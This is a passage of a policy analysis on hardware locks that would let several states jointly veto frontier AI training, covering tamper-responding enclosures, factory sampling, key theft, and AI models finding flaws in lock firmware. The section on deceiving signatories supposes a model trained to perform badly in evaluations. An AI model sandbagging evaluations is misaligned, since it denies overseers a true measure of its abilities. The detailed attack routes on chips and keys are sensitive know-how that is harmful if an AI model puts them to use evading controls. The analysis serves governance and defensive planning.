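Ansari's scale has four steps. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist, and "near-term" means that the remaining work is engineering. "Requires research and development" means that an idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means that it has no clear route to one. Ansari based the ratings on a survey of published work rather than on tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

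Ansari puts control of training runs by several parties in the "speculative" group. Checking three signatures is scarcely harder than checking one, but the rating covers the complete system, and Ansari lists as open questions how to manage the keys, who should sign, what happens when a signatory doesn't answer, and how much delay the approvals would add.

Petrie's estimate for firmware licences now looks optimistic. In April 2024 he thought developers could produce a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. Two years later, Ansari still described no governance-grade version. Part of the reason may be commercial, as only the manufacturers can sign the firmware and nobody has required them to do this work. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, also point to the variety of chips and networks, so one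 working version wouldn't automatically suit them all.

The power-measuring prototype in the table takes readings from outside the AI chip, so it is far from being an interlock that can hold back a job. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) presents a working gate of that kind on a much smaller scale, built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. El-Hadedy designed it to protect accelerators from faulty or hostile software rather than to enforce treaties.

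In this system, a job is one matrix multiplication, and software normally starts it by writing 12 instructions to the accelerator. El-Hadedy's gate prevents software from writing them directly. A separate board approves a job by encrypting all 12 instructions together with a serial number. The gate holds the instructions until it has checked the whole set and confirmed that the serial number is higher than the last. It then marks the number as used and writes the instructions to the accelerator itself. In tests with a small language model on the accelerator, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked 14,700 others that El-Hadedy had altered or sent a second time. It added about ten microseconds to each job, or around two milliseconds to the 210 jobs in one pass through the model.

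El-Hadedy also simulated a gate that checked each instruction separately, and it let through jobs that combined parts of two approved jobs. Governments would face the same danger if they signed the parts of an application separately. The company in A could combine the list of chips from a large run of harmless work with the permission for a small training run, so each signature has to cover the complete file.

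The experiment is still far from a lock on A's data centre. Its single authority shares a secret key with the gate, so several states couldn't use it as it is without trusting each other with that key. A human authority couldn't approve every matrix multiplication in a 29-day run, so a guarantee processor would have to do it under rules that the governments had signed beforehand. El-Hadedy also assumes that nobody attacks the hardware physically and that only trusted software can reset it, because a reset erases the gate's key and its record of used approvals. The assumption about resets may not hold in A's data centre, where A's staff would control the power switch.

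## Sealing the chip and checking how it was made

The chips are in A's buildings, so A's staff control much more than the power switch. If A's government decides to escape the lock, its engineers can take some chips to a laboratory and practise breaking it for as long as they like. Most work on chip security has dealt with cases where the owner wants the protection and an outsider attacks it. O'Gara and colleagues point out that here the users themselves could be the attackers.

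The strength of protection needed depends partly on whether A minds getting caught. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who spend little and fear discovery, those who spend heavily but want to stay hidden, and those who spend heavily and don't care who knows. A might attack the chips secretly for years and then openly on the day it leaves the treaty. Petrie designed his embedded off-switches mainly to stop a private group from running a secret billion-dollar project to unlock 10,000 or more chips. He treats stopping an open attack by a state as a more ambitious goal, but that kind of attack matters most to B and C.

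### Seals, sensors and self-destruction

Tamper-evident protection lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has got in, as a broken seal does, but it doesn't keep anyone out. Tamper-resistant protection makes an attack too expensive for some attackers but not all. Tamper-responding protection detects an attack and reacts, for instance by erasing keys or destroying the chip. O'Gara and colleagues reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the skill or money to defeat, so a chip could be tamper-proof against a company but not against a state.

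Seals are enough if B and C only want to know what A's chips have done, but not if they want a veto. If A openly breaks the seals on 100,000 chips, B and C find out, but A still gets its training run. Petrie and Aarne therefore want rule-enforcing chips to disable themselves permanently before an attacker can get past the guarantee processor.

To do that, the chip has to detect the attack. One kind of sensing enclosure has a thin electrical conductor running back and forth through its walls. If a drill cuts the conductor, a circuit inside detects the change in its electrical properties. Another kind fills the enclosure with radio waves and measures how they reflect, though tests of the prototype that Petrie and Aarne describe have used only metal probes. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, unusual voltages and sudden changes in temperature. All of these need a battery, because otherwise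 A could turn them off by unplugging the chip before opening it.

A physically unclonable function works without a battery. Manufacturing leaves small differences between enclosures, which a circuit can measure and turn into a secret key. Drilling through the wall changes the measurements, so the chip can no longer produce the key or decrypt anything that depends on it. Producing the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. So in a design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the same circuit then monitors the enclosure once it has the key, and deletes the key if it detects tampering.

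Losing a key doesn't necessarily disable a chip permanently. If the key decrypts firmware that the chip needs to run, A needs only one unencrypted copy of that firmware to restart every chip it has opened. Petrie and Aarne warn that one employee of the manufacturer could leak such a copy.

They list several ways to destroy the chip itself. A capacitor inside the enclosure could send a damaging voltage surge through the chip, which would need only simple additions to existing hardware. The designer could instead spread thousands or millions of tiny one-way switches, called antifuses, across the chip, and triggering them would disable it permanently. This is highly effective but has to be built into the chip from the start. A more experimental method uses nanothermite, a thin layer of reactive material that burns through the circuits when a small electrical pulse ignites it.

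False alarms are expensive because each one permanently destroys a chip. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every 100 years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose 1,000 chips a year, or about 80 during the 29-day training run. A hostile engineer could also set off alarms to sabotage the data centre.

Heat also makes sealing difficult. Nvidia's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, far more than the smart cards and small processors covered by most research on tamper protection. Air cooling needs holes in the enclosure, which Petrie and Aarne suggest filling with a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for a tool. For liquid cooling, the coolant could stay in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the enclosure wall.

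An enclosure for a whole rack would be quicker to develop than one for each chip. But some chips in the rack will fail, and opening it for repairs weakens the security. The builder could include spare chips and never open the rack, although an attacker who got in would then reach all the chips at once.

### What a security certificate covers

Some commercial devices already have sensing enclosures. FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for equipment that protects cryptographic keys, has four levels. At level 2, tampering must leave visible signs. At level 3, a device must erase its keys if someone opens its cover. Level 4 requires an envelope that detects attempts to get in from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

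In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of the four, though an older IBM device had been publicly broken. Neither company publishes much about its defences, so the lack of a known break is hard to interpret. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, but they find it hard to estimate the cost per device.

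The standard suits an owner, such as a bank, that wants its device to stay secure. If a thief takes the device, the protection needs to hold only until the bank notices the loss and replaces its keys. Erasing the keys also defeats the thief, since he wants the keys. A, however, wants the computing power and doesn't need the keys if it can make the chip work without them. It also has months, a laboratory and thousands of identical chips to practise on.

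An attacker with enough time to image or modify a chip can copy its design and extract its secrets, a problem raised in the description of a talk on flexHEG at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025). O'Gara and colleagues suggest extending standards like the top two FIPS levels to cover high-performance chips and side channels, which leak information through things like timing and power use.

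### The attacks of 2025

Much cheaper attacks have defeated confidential computing, which data centres already use. In September 2025, KU Leuven announced that its researchers and colleagues at the University of Birmingham had broken Intel's and AMD's protections with hardware that cost less than 50 euros. The attack, called Battering RAM, needs brief access to the server, and an inspector who examined the machine afterwards might find no trace of it.

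In October, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from newer Intel and AMD systems. The equipment cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. The researchers could also use stolen keys to defeat remote attestation by Nvidia's AI chips, so an attacker could run AI work without the protection the chips are supposed to have.

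In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel replied that its position hadn't changed and that its products aren't meant to withstand such physical attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for not planning a fix. AMD did release fixes in December for a different flaw that also required physical access, and *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes them as an extra layer of defence. Schneier (2025) objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly what such technology is supposed to protect against.

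A shared veto can't rely on these products alone, whoever is right about them. In the interim scheme described earlier, auditors renew a chip's licence after they see signed records of its recent work. If A can steal the signing keys with $1,000 of equipment, it can sign false records. B and C would need at least cameras, seals or their own inspectors around the servers. Ansari quotes a similar warning from RAND that security features built to separate cloud customers don't protect an AI chip's operation from physical attack.

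These attacks are weaker evidence about flexHEG because the servers had no sensing enclosure. An attacker would have to get through flexHEG's enclosure first.

### Permissive action links

The United States has long used locks to stop people who physically hold a device from using it. By the early 1960s, it kept many nuclear warheads on its allies' bases in Europe, some of them mounted on allied aircraft and guarded by only a few American soldiers. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for nuclear weapons in NATO. Each link kept the warhead from arming until someone entered a code, which American commanders held elsewhere. Later versions locked up after several wrong attempts, and some weapons could also destroy their own vital parts if someone tried to open them.

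The lock only had to hold against a government with its own weapons laboratory until American forces could recover or destroy the warhead.

B and C would have no troops near A's data centres, but they could use the time to impose sanctions, refuse further signatures or prepare sabotage. They would get that time only if they knew an attack had begun. A could practise secretly on a few chips for two years and start unlocking the rest only when it had a reliable method.

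From then on, the time needed to unlock each chip matters most. At one chip per day each, 100 laboratories would need 1,000 days to unlock 100,000 chips. At ten minutes per chip, they would finish in a week by working around the clock. Chips also age much faster than warheads. The Epoch AI figures that Petrie and Aarne cite suggest that chips stop being useful for frontier work 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation launches, so a delay of 1,000 days could use up much of their useful life. The delay would be shorter if A's own AI helped it find flaws faster.

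### One device that rivals can trust

A also has reason to be suspicious, because whoever designs the lock could hide a second way to control A's chips. Chipmakers reject even the appearance of such controls. Nvidia's August 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by David Reber Jr., declared that the company's chips do not and should not have backdoors or kill switches, according to PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025). A shared lock would be public and part of a treaty, but it would still let outsiders disable a chip against its owner's wishes.

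Aarne and Petrie consider three ways to produce a lock that rivals could accept. The quickest is to adapt existing security hardware. Commercial designs are a poor starting point because their makers rush them to market and build them to resist less dangerous attackers. Open designs are more promising because every bloc can inspect them. Examples are OpenTitan, a design for a security chip; Caliptra, which helps a data-centre chip check its own firmware; and seL4, the core of an operating system, which has mathematical proofs that it works as specified.

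Publishing a design doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a carefully hidden flaw. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. An international review could therefore require the designers to justify every choice. A government that still isn't satisfied could ask for a completely new joint design, in which all sides must accept the reason for each choice. This takes longer, but Aarne and Petrie think it may be necessary for the enclosure, because its strength is much harder to prove than the correctness of firmware.

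If the blocs can't work together even on that, each can supply its own guarantee processor, much as in the three-processor design described earlier. In Aarne and Petrie's version for two blocs, the device locks if the processors' outputs differ. The comparison circuit would also need an enclosure that both blocs trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, although two walls would make cooling harder.

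They say that a rise in overhead from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost, for example, wouldn't be fatal to the proposal. If a chip costs $30,000, security for 100,000 chips would then cost $300 million instead of $150 million. A third bloc's copy might bring the overhead to about 15%. That is within the 20% that Petrie and Aarne guessed developers would accept with strong support from leaders, but well above the 5% they guessed for an ordinary regulation.

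The blocs could also make each other's enclosures, since each has every reason to build a strong one around the other's chips. Aarne and Petrie wouldn't extend this to the guarantee processor, because B could hide a flaw in the licence check and use it to restrict A's chips. The enclosure carries a similar risk, because B could wreck A's data centres if it knew a secret way to trigger the self-destruct mechanism.

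Another approach requires trust in fewer complicated devices. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose putting simple, single-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres and doing the confidential checking in one special data centre that all sides have inspected. They think such a system could be possible within a few years of serious effort, but it is meant to verify compliance and wouldn't by itself prevent a training run that C had refused to sign.

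### Watching the factory

A trusted design helps little if someone alters the chips during manufacture. The *flex HEGs memo* left the security of the assembly chain for later work, and Aarne and Petrie address it. They focus mainly on the guarantee processor, which has to be the same in every device.

Under the proposal, the machines in the processor's factory would make only the agreed design unless an international representative authorised a change. The factory would have cameras and inspectors from each major bloc on site, and its staff would undergo background checks. Each finished processor would then go to a randomly chosen testing facility that its manufacturer doesn't run, in packaging that shows whether anyone has opened it.

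Testers would examine some of the completed devices much more thoroughly. They would feed the devices unexpected inputs, attack the enclosures to see whether the chips disable themselves, and compare detailed images of the circuits with the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one device in 1,000.

If the testers choose each device with probability p, an altered one escapes with probability 1 − p, and all n altered devices escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of testing at least one of them is therefore

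1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Aarne and Petrie use this formula to get a 63% chance that the sample includes at least one device from a batch of 1,000 altered devices, although their footnote mislabels this as the chance that it includes none.

| Altered devices | Chance of testing at least one, if testers take 1 in 1,000 | Chance if testers take 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
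| 3,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

For a million devices, the higher rate means 10,000 thorough tests instead of 1,000. A test helps only if it reveals the alteration. Aarne and Petrie would save money by doing the most expensive imaging on only part of the sample. If that part is a tenth, and only imaging can reveal a backdoor, testers have a 10% chance of catching 1,000 altered devices.

The testers also have to choose the sample themselves, after production. Aarne and Petrie would hand out the remaining devices to customers at random, so that an attacker couldn't arrange to buy the whole altered batch. This works well against a small buyer, but if A buys 60% of all chips, it will receive about 60% of any altered batch anyway.

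The procedures would be public, and anyone who found a weakness would be paid, including intelligence agencies that get permission to attack the factory. Keeping the procedures secret would give little protection, because the most likely attackers are the member states, which already know how the oversight works.

### How many altered chips an attacker needs

A secret frontier training run needs an enormous amount of computation, so A would have to alter a large share of the chips used for it. If the factory altered 100,000 chips, a sample of one in every 1,000 would include about 100 of them. If it altered only 10,000, the chance that the sample would include none of them is about 1 in 22,000.

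A rule that limits the size of clusters is more vulnerable. O'Gara and colleagues describe how a few altered devices could connect clusters that are supposed to be separate. The other chips would stay within their permitted amounts of work while the altered ones passed results between clusters. An attacker would need to alter perhaps dozens of devices instead of tens of thousands, and the sampling would probably miss them.

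One altered chip may be enough to steal a model. A chip has to decrypt a model's weights to use them, and if the altered chip lets its owner copy them out, the owner can then make as many more copies as it likes. If the model is too big for one chip, the owner might load it in pieces. A random sample of one in every 1,000 chips has a 0.1% chance of including the altered one.

This matters if the veto covers deployment. Model locking was supposed to keep a finished model from running elsewhere without a key. With one altered chip, the company could extract the model and run it on unlocked chips, and B and C could not stop it by refusing to sign. Sampling at the factory therefore protects much better against secret training than against the extraction of a finished model.

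### Inspections and missing chips

Bloc A may also alter chips after delivery instead of at the factory. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose a registry that records who owns each locked chip and preferably where it is. They think the blocs could do without a registry only if the chips were perfectly tamper-proof and always blocked violations, and if no competing chips were unlocked. They consider this combination very unlikely at first.

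Inspectors would pick serial numbers at random and ask A to show them those chips. If they examined one chip in 1,000 every month, they would have a 70% chance of finding at least one of 100 altered chips within a year. This assumes that the damage remains visible and that A can't swap a chip before the inspectors reach it.

Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing, particularly if cameras also monitored the racks. The chips could record every time they were switched off, and A would have to explain the gaps. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each chip regularly send a signed message that its enclosure is intact, with inspectors going to check if the messages stop.

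A chip can also help prove where it is. A server in a known place sends it a random challenge, which the chip signs and returns. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem nearer. B and C would need several trusted servers, some of them close to A's data centres. If A had extracted the chip's private key, though, another device could answer in the chip's place.

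Starting the registry at the factory would be easiest, since nobody has a complete list of the AI chips now in use. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner, but its search for large data centres had located only 15% of the total.

Some locked chips will still go missing. If 2,000 disappear on their way to C, they will stop working when their licences expire, unless C can renew the licences alone or has broken the lock. The immediate danger is that C's engineers will study the missing chips in a laboratory and develop an attack that they could later use on all the others. Even 20 chips might be enough for this. The other governments can refuse to license the missing serial numbers, but this won't prevent anyone from taking the chips apart.

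Aarne and Petrie want owners to dispose of failed chips in a way that others can verify, for example by sending them to a trusted facility for destruction. Without that rule, an owner could hide working chips by reporting them as broken. If A had a million chips and 2% were expected to fail each year, it could write off 100,000 in five years, as many as it needs for the training run in the example. The blocs could agree to replace a failed chip only in exchange for the old one. A chip lost at sea would then still count toward A's total, and A would have one fewer to use.

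## Could a leader with better AI break the lock?

How much A's engineers learn from chips in a laboratory depends on their skill, and A's AI may add a great deal to it. This is the basis of an objection to the whole proposal, which has four premises:

1. A holds its chips, so it can attack them freely.
2. A's AI finds flaws in the lock that nobody else can find.
3. A can use a flaw on enough chips for a frontier training run before B and C notice.
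4. B and C then can't catch up.

If all four are true, the lock fails against the state that B and C most want to restrain. Nobody disputes that A holds its chips. Whether the other three are true depends partly on how A gets around the lock. A could defeat the device, steal B's and C's keys, or get their signatures by deceiving them about a training run.

### What AI can do to computer networks

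Most of the evidence on AI and hacking concerns software and networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first access to complete control, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also finished a second range, Cooling Tower. In December, AISI published results for Zero Energy, its hardest range, which has stronger protections and no planted way in.

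| Model | Range | Runs that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

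An unrelated fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, its first model at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. AISI thinks the behaviour it saw on Zero Energy supports that rating, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

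The test had important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI responding to the attack. A setup error let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

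These limits matter less when A attacks its own chips, because A's government would use a model without safeguards, start with full access, and have the local security team on its side. They matter much more when A tries to break into the offices where B and C keep their keys.

### Stealing the keys

In Zero Energy, the models had to obtain an administrator's credential from a research network. A government's private key is harder to reach if it stays offline in a hardware security module (HSM) in a safe. B and C shouldn't let the online keys that sign ordinary licences approve large runs.

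A could instead attack the computers around an offline key. If it secretly changed the file that B's officers load into the HSM, they would sign a permission they had never read. To prevent this, the officers could compute the file's hash on several machines from different suppliers and compare the results before signing.

A also needs to steal two keys, because it has only its own. If it had a 20% chance of stealing each, and the two attempts were independent, it would have a 4% chance of getting both. If B and C used the same model of HSM, one flaw might expose both keys, and the chance could be closer to 20%.

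A would use a forged permission only on its own chips, so B might never see it. The chips could report every permission they have used, and B could compare the reports with its own log of signatures. This would expose the forgery unless A could also make the chips send false reports.

### Defeating the device

Petrie and Aarne treat attacks that don't require opening the enclosure as scalable. A flaw in the firmware might let A free 100,000 chips almost at once, while a physical attack has to succeed on each chip separately. AI has so far been most useful for finding flaws in code, which are more dangerous to B and C than physical attacks.

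MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence about the lock itself in *Mjolnir*. They used AI agents to search for bugs in Caliptra and OpenTitan, two of the open designs that Aarne and Petrie consider promising starting points, and in OpenPRoT, which provides firmware for similar security chips. The projects' maintainers confirmed that 64 of the findings were previously unknown and security-relevant.

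Some of the 64 bugs the agents found are missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with an additional physical attack, and the researchers never attacked real hardware. The agents may therefore have found fewer than 64 ways to open a lock. But a maker can't repair a flaw in a chip's circuits or permanent startup code after manufacture, so the flaw stays in every chip already sold.

The experiment also bears on whether A's AI would find flaws that others miss. MacDonald and colleagues tested their system on 34 known bugs in Caliptra. It found 10 with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with the more capable Gemini 4 Argon. The better model helped considerably but still missed half the bugs.

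Other researchers have used AI against protections in finished products. In May 2026, the security firm Calif used Mythos Preview to help bypass a memory protection built into Apple's M5 chip, according to *First Apple M5 memory exploit discovered using Anthropic AI* from Tom's Hardware. Kamel (2026) reports in *Apple’s macOS Security Reportedly Cracked With Help From Claude Mythos* that Calif stressed human expertise still played a major part.

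AI can also help with physical attacks. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes agents that reduce the expertise and cost needed to extract secrets from a device's physical emissions. *ProcReverser* (2026) automates experiments on processors whose internal design is unknown, reducing the expert work needed for each new chip.

The security firm Eclypsium showed that the server around the AI chip can also have weaknesses. It changed an AI model's answers to medical and national security questions by tampering with hardware on an Nvidia platform, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. The attack worked only with some security settings switched off, and Nvidia said that strong memory protections can block it. One possible entry point was the small computer that manages a server remotely, a part that Petrie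 and Aarne suggest turning into a guarantee processor.

None of these results involves a sealed enclosure with working tamper sensors. AI could plan an attack on one and interpret the measurements, but people or robots would still have to carry it out, and each mistake could destroy a chip. A's AI is therefore a more immediate threat to the lock's code than to its enclosure.

### Deceiving the governments that sign

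A could also request approval for a training run that looks routine, without tampering with the lock or the keys. If B and C sign, the chips will work as designed, so tamper protection won't help.

The chips can't detect what A plans to use the model for, and B and C have to judge its abilities from tests. A could train the model to perform badly in the evaluations between stages of the run, or offer B and C too little computing power to test it properly.

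AISI's work shows how much the testing budget matters. In one series of tests, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads or writes) per task so that it could compare them over time, and it warns that this limit understates their abilities. On its cyber ranges, models were still improving at 100 million tokens. If B and C tested on a small budget, they would underestimate even an honest company's model.

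A's company may not know what it has built either. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that tests over the previous few days had shown significant advances in Astra. OpenAI had concluded only the night before that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. B and C would usually know less about a model than its developer. If a forecast turned out wrong, they would struggle to prove that A had lied.

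A signature obtained by deception covers only one run, and B and C would be more careful next time. But if that run produced a model that could find a flaw in the lock, A wouldn't need them to sign again.

### Whether B and C would notice

Searching for flaws with AI takes little space or money by a government's standards. In October 2026 OpenAI ran an automated search of Linux, the operating system on most servers, and produced working attacks on 948 distinct flaws for about $1.2 million, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). The agents took 12 hours to list 2,308 possible bugs and 30 hours to reproduce 1,724 of them.

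Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to help expose such efforts. Agencies could watch for AI researchers who suddenly change their behaviour, infiltrate rival agencies, look for unexplained buildings in satellite images, and investigate companies that might be fronts. Intelligence agencies have helped find undeclared nuclear facilities before. A secret data centre resembles such a facility, but a small team with 20 chips doesn't, so an informant is more likely than a satellite to expose the team.

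Using the flaw may be easier to detect than finding it. If A had to open 100,000 enclosures, inspectors would have a good chance of finding damage. But using a firmware flaw would leave the seals intact, and A might be able to make the chips report that they were answering customers' questions. A could then do the 29-day training run in a known data centre, with no new building and perhaps no unusual use of power.

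B and C would need evidence that doesn't come from the chips being checked. They could measure the network traffic with their own equipment, or re-run a sample of the work that A claims to have done, as Shavit proposed. Without such checks, A could plausibly use a firmware flaw at scale before anyone noticed, though it would have much more trouble hiding a physical attack.

### Whether B and C could catch up

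Leads in AI hacking have been fairly short so far. Haigh told British organisations that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best models by four to six months. He expects them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, the gap was six to ten months. B and C might therefore find the same flaw about half a year after A.

AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Half a year is also long enough for A to complete six consecutive 29-day runs. These gaps were measured while the followers were free to train, and B and C would fall further behind if the lock still bound them after A had escaped it.

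### When the lock holds only the others

Aarne and Petrie describe a worst case in which a state secretly discovers a flaw that can free a very large number of chips quickly. It frees its own chips, then withholds its signature from everyone else. The other states can't change the rules, and their chips may stop altogether when their permissions expire. Aarne and Petrie warn that even the possibility of this could make a rule-enforcing system unacceptable to many important states.

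If two of the three blocs can extend the existing rules, B and C can keep their chips running, but they can't start a large training run without A's signature. They would then have less reason to rely on A's promise to share than they did before the lock, because they could no longer respond to a broken promise by racing.

If A violated an agreement that only verifies what chips do, B and C would fall less far behind, because their chips would have no locks to remove. Suppose B and C discover the violation after 60 days. With verification alone, they can resume large runs at once, and A has had time for two 29-day runs. If they first need 120 days to remove the locks, A has had 180 days, enough for six runs.

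Aarne and Petrie think a lock would be better than verification alone if a state could gain a decisive advantage, or do catastrophic damage, by breaking the rules for a very short time. A response would then come too late. They don't find this plausible at present if verification works almost in real time, because the state might have to complete the decisive act within a few hours.

### The leader's veto over repairs

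If every change to the firmware needs all three signatures, A can also veto the repair of a flaw that it is exploiting. If B's engineers discover the flaw and write a patch, A can refuse to sign it, or ask for months of further review, without admitting why.

B and C could pressure A by letting the old version expire. But this would lock the chips still under shared control, while the chips A had freed kept working.

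If two blocs could approve a repair, no single bloc could veto it, but B and C could use a "repair" to restrict A's chips, because a chip can't check whether an update only repairs a flaw. The designers could reduce this danger by separating the code that checks signatures from the file that contains the rules. Changing the code would require two signatures, while changing the rules would still require all three. B and C could still hide a restriction in the code, but A's experts would have less code to examine.

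Even a quick repair works only on chips that still accept updates. It could protect chips that A hasn't freed yet and stop other owners from using the flaw, but it wouldn't recapture the chips A already controls. It could also help attackers, because anyone who compares the old and new versions can learn what was wrong. Owners who haven't installed the repair can then use that knowledge until their old version expires.

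Fixing flaws also tends to take longer than finding them. When OpenAI finished its ten-day scan and analysis of Linux, the maintainers had patched 61 of the flaws, and 43 more had patches waiting. OpenAI's system had written a patch for each flaw, but people had to review them. Patches to a lock would need the same review, followed by signatures from three governments.

The treaty could instead give B and C an emergency release that frees their own chips when they both sign. The lock would still be broken, but it would no longer bind only A's rivals. However, B and C could then end the restrictions together whenever they liked, even if A had kept its promises. If every pair of blocs had the same right, A and B could also use it against C.

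### Making the lock harder to break

A small lock gives A's AI less code to search. In the Linux experiment, the agents first narrowed more than 40 million lines to about 7%, roughly 2.8 million, and then found 948 exploitable flaws, or about one per 3,000 lines. At that rate, a lock with 30,000 lines would contain about ten. A carefully written lock should have far fewer, but the bugs in Caliptra and OpenTitan show that openness and attention to security don't remove every flaw.

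Mathematical proofs that the code meets its specification, like those for seL4, could rule out many of the remaining errors. But if the specification leaves out a necessary check, the code can satisfy it and still be unsafe. For example, Caliptra's firmware once accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender was authorized to give them. A proof would have revealed this only if the specification required that check.

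Proofs also assume that the hardware works correctly, and an attacker may deliberately make it fail. OpenTitan's firmware therefore sometimes rechecks a value immediately after it passes a test, which would be redundant if the processor never made mistakes. B and C would need the proof, extra checks like this and the sealed enclosure.

B and C can also use AI to search for flaws. MacDonald and colleagues built their system for the people who maintain these designs, and over four months it scanned more than 800 proposed code changes in three projects. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* also presents AI as a way to harden systems and detect threats. In principle, B and C have an advantage because they can search before the chips are made, and A can attack only the flaws they miss.

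They need to search repeatedly. When MacDonald and colleagues ran the same scan five times, 16 of 25 issues appeared in only one run. Suppose a lock has 20 flaws and each scan has a 50% chance of finding any one of them, independently of earlier scans. After five scans, the chance of having found all 20 is

(1 − 0.5⁵)²⁰ = 0.53

and after ten scans it is 0.98. But repetition won't help with a flaw that B's and C's models can never recognise. They could ask A to let its best model examine the lock before they agree to use it, though A might weaken the model for the test or keep some findings to itself.

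The tools are also worse at finding the kinds of mistakes that matter for a lock. *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Forescout used AI to examine ten pieces of networking software. They confirmed 99 flaws, but their system rediscovered only 33 of 82 known ones and had more trouble with logic and design errors than with memory errors. Of the 34 known bugs in Caliptra, 15 involved problems such as missing permission checks, faulty checks of identity or signatures, or conditions that could change between a check and its use.

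Forescout's automated inspection cost about six times as much when the software's source code was unavailable. This is a good reason to publish the lock's code, because A could afford the extra cost of studying a secret design, but independent researchers and smaller states might not be able to.

Checking the circuits is harder still. In tests on standard sample designs, language models identified malicious changes with up to 97% accuracy, according to TechRadar's *AI can detect malicious chip vulnerabilities with a 97% success rate*. An attacker with the same tool could keep revising a change until the tool missed it. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) reports that researchers haven't yet developed language-model tools specifically for securing systems that combine several chips in one package.

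The designers could also combine several different locks. If A had to break three designs and had a 50% chance of breaking each within a year, its chance of breaking all three in that time would be 12.5%, again assuming the attempts are independent. But Calif reported that once Mythos Preview has learned to attack one class of problem, it can handle nearly any problem of that class. If the three design teams made the same kind of mistake, breaking all three locks would therefore be much easier than solving three separate problems.

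Short expiry dates help against stolen licences and outdated rules, but they have no effect on a freed chip. In the worst case they also favour A, because the chips of B and C would stop sooner after A refused to sign. Long licences for ordinary services would reduce this danger by giving B and C time to look for a response.

### How long the lock has to hold

A locked chip might do useful frontier work for about three years, and the AI available to attack it would keep improving during that time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. Over three years, doubling every eight months would make the tasks about 23 times as long, and doubling every 4.7 months would make them about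 200 times as long.

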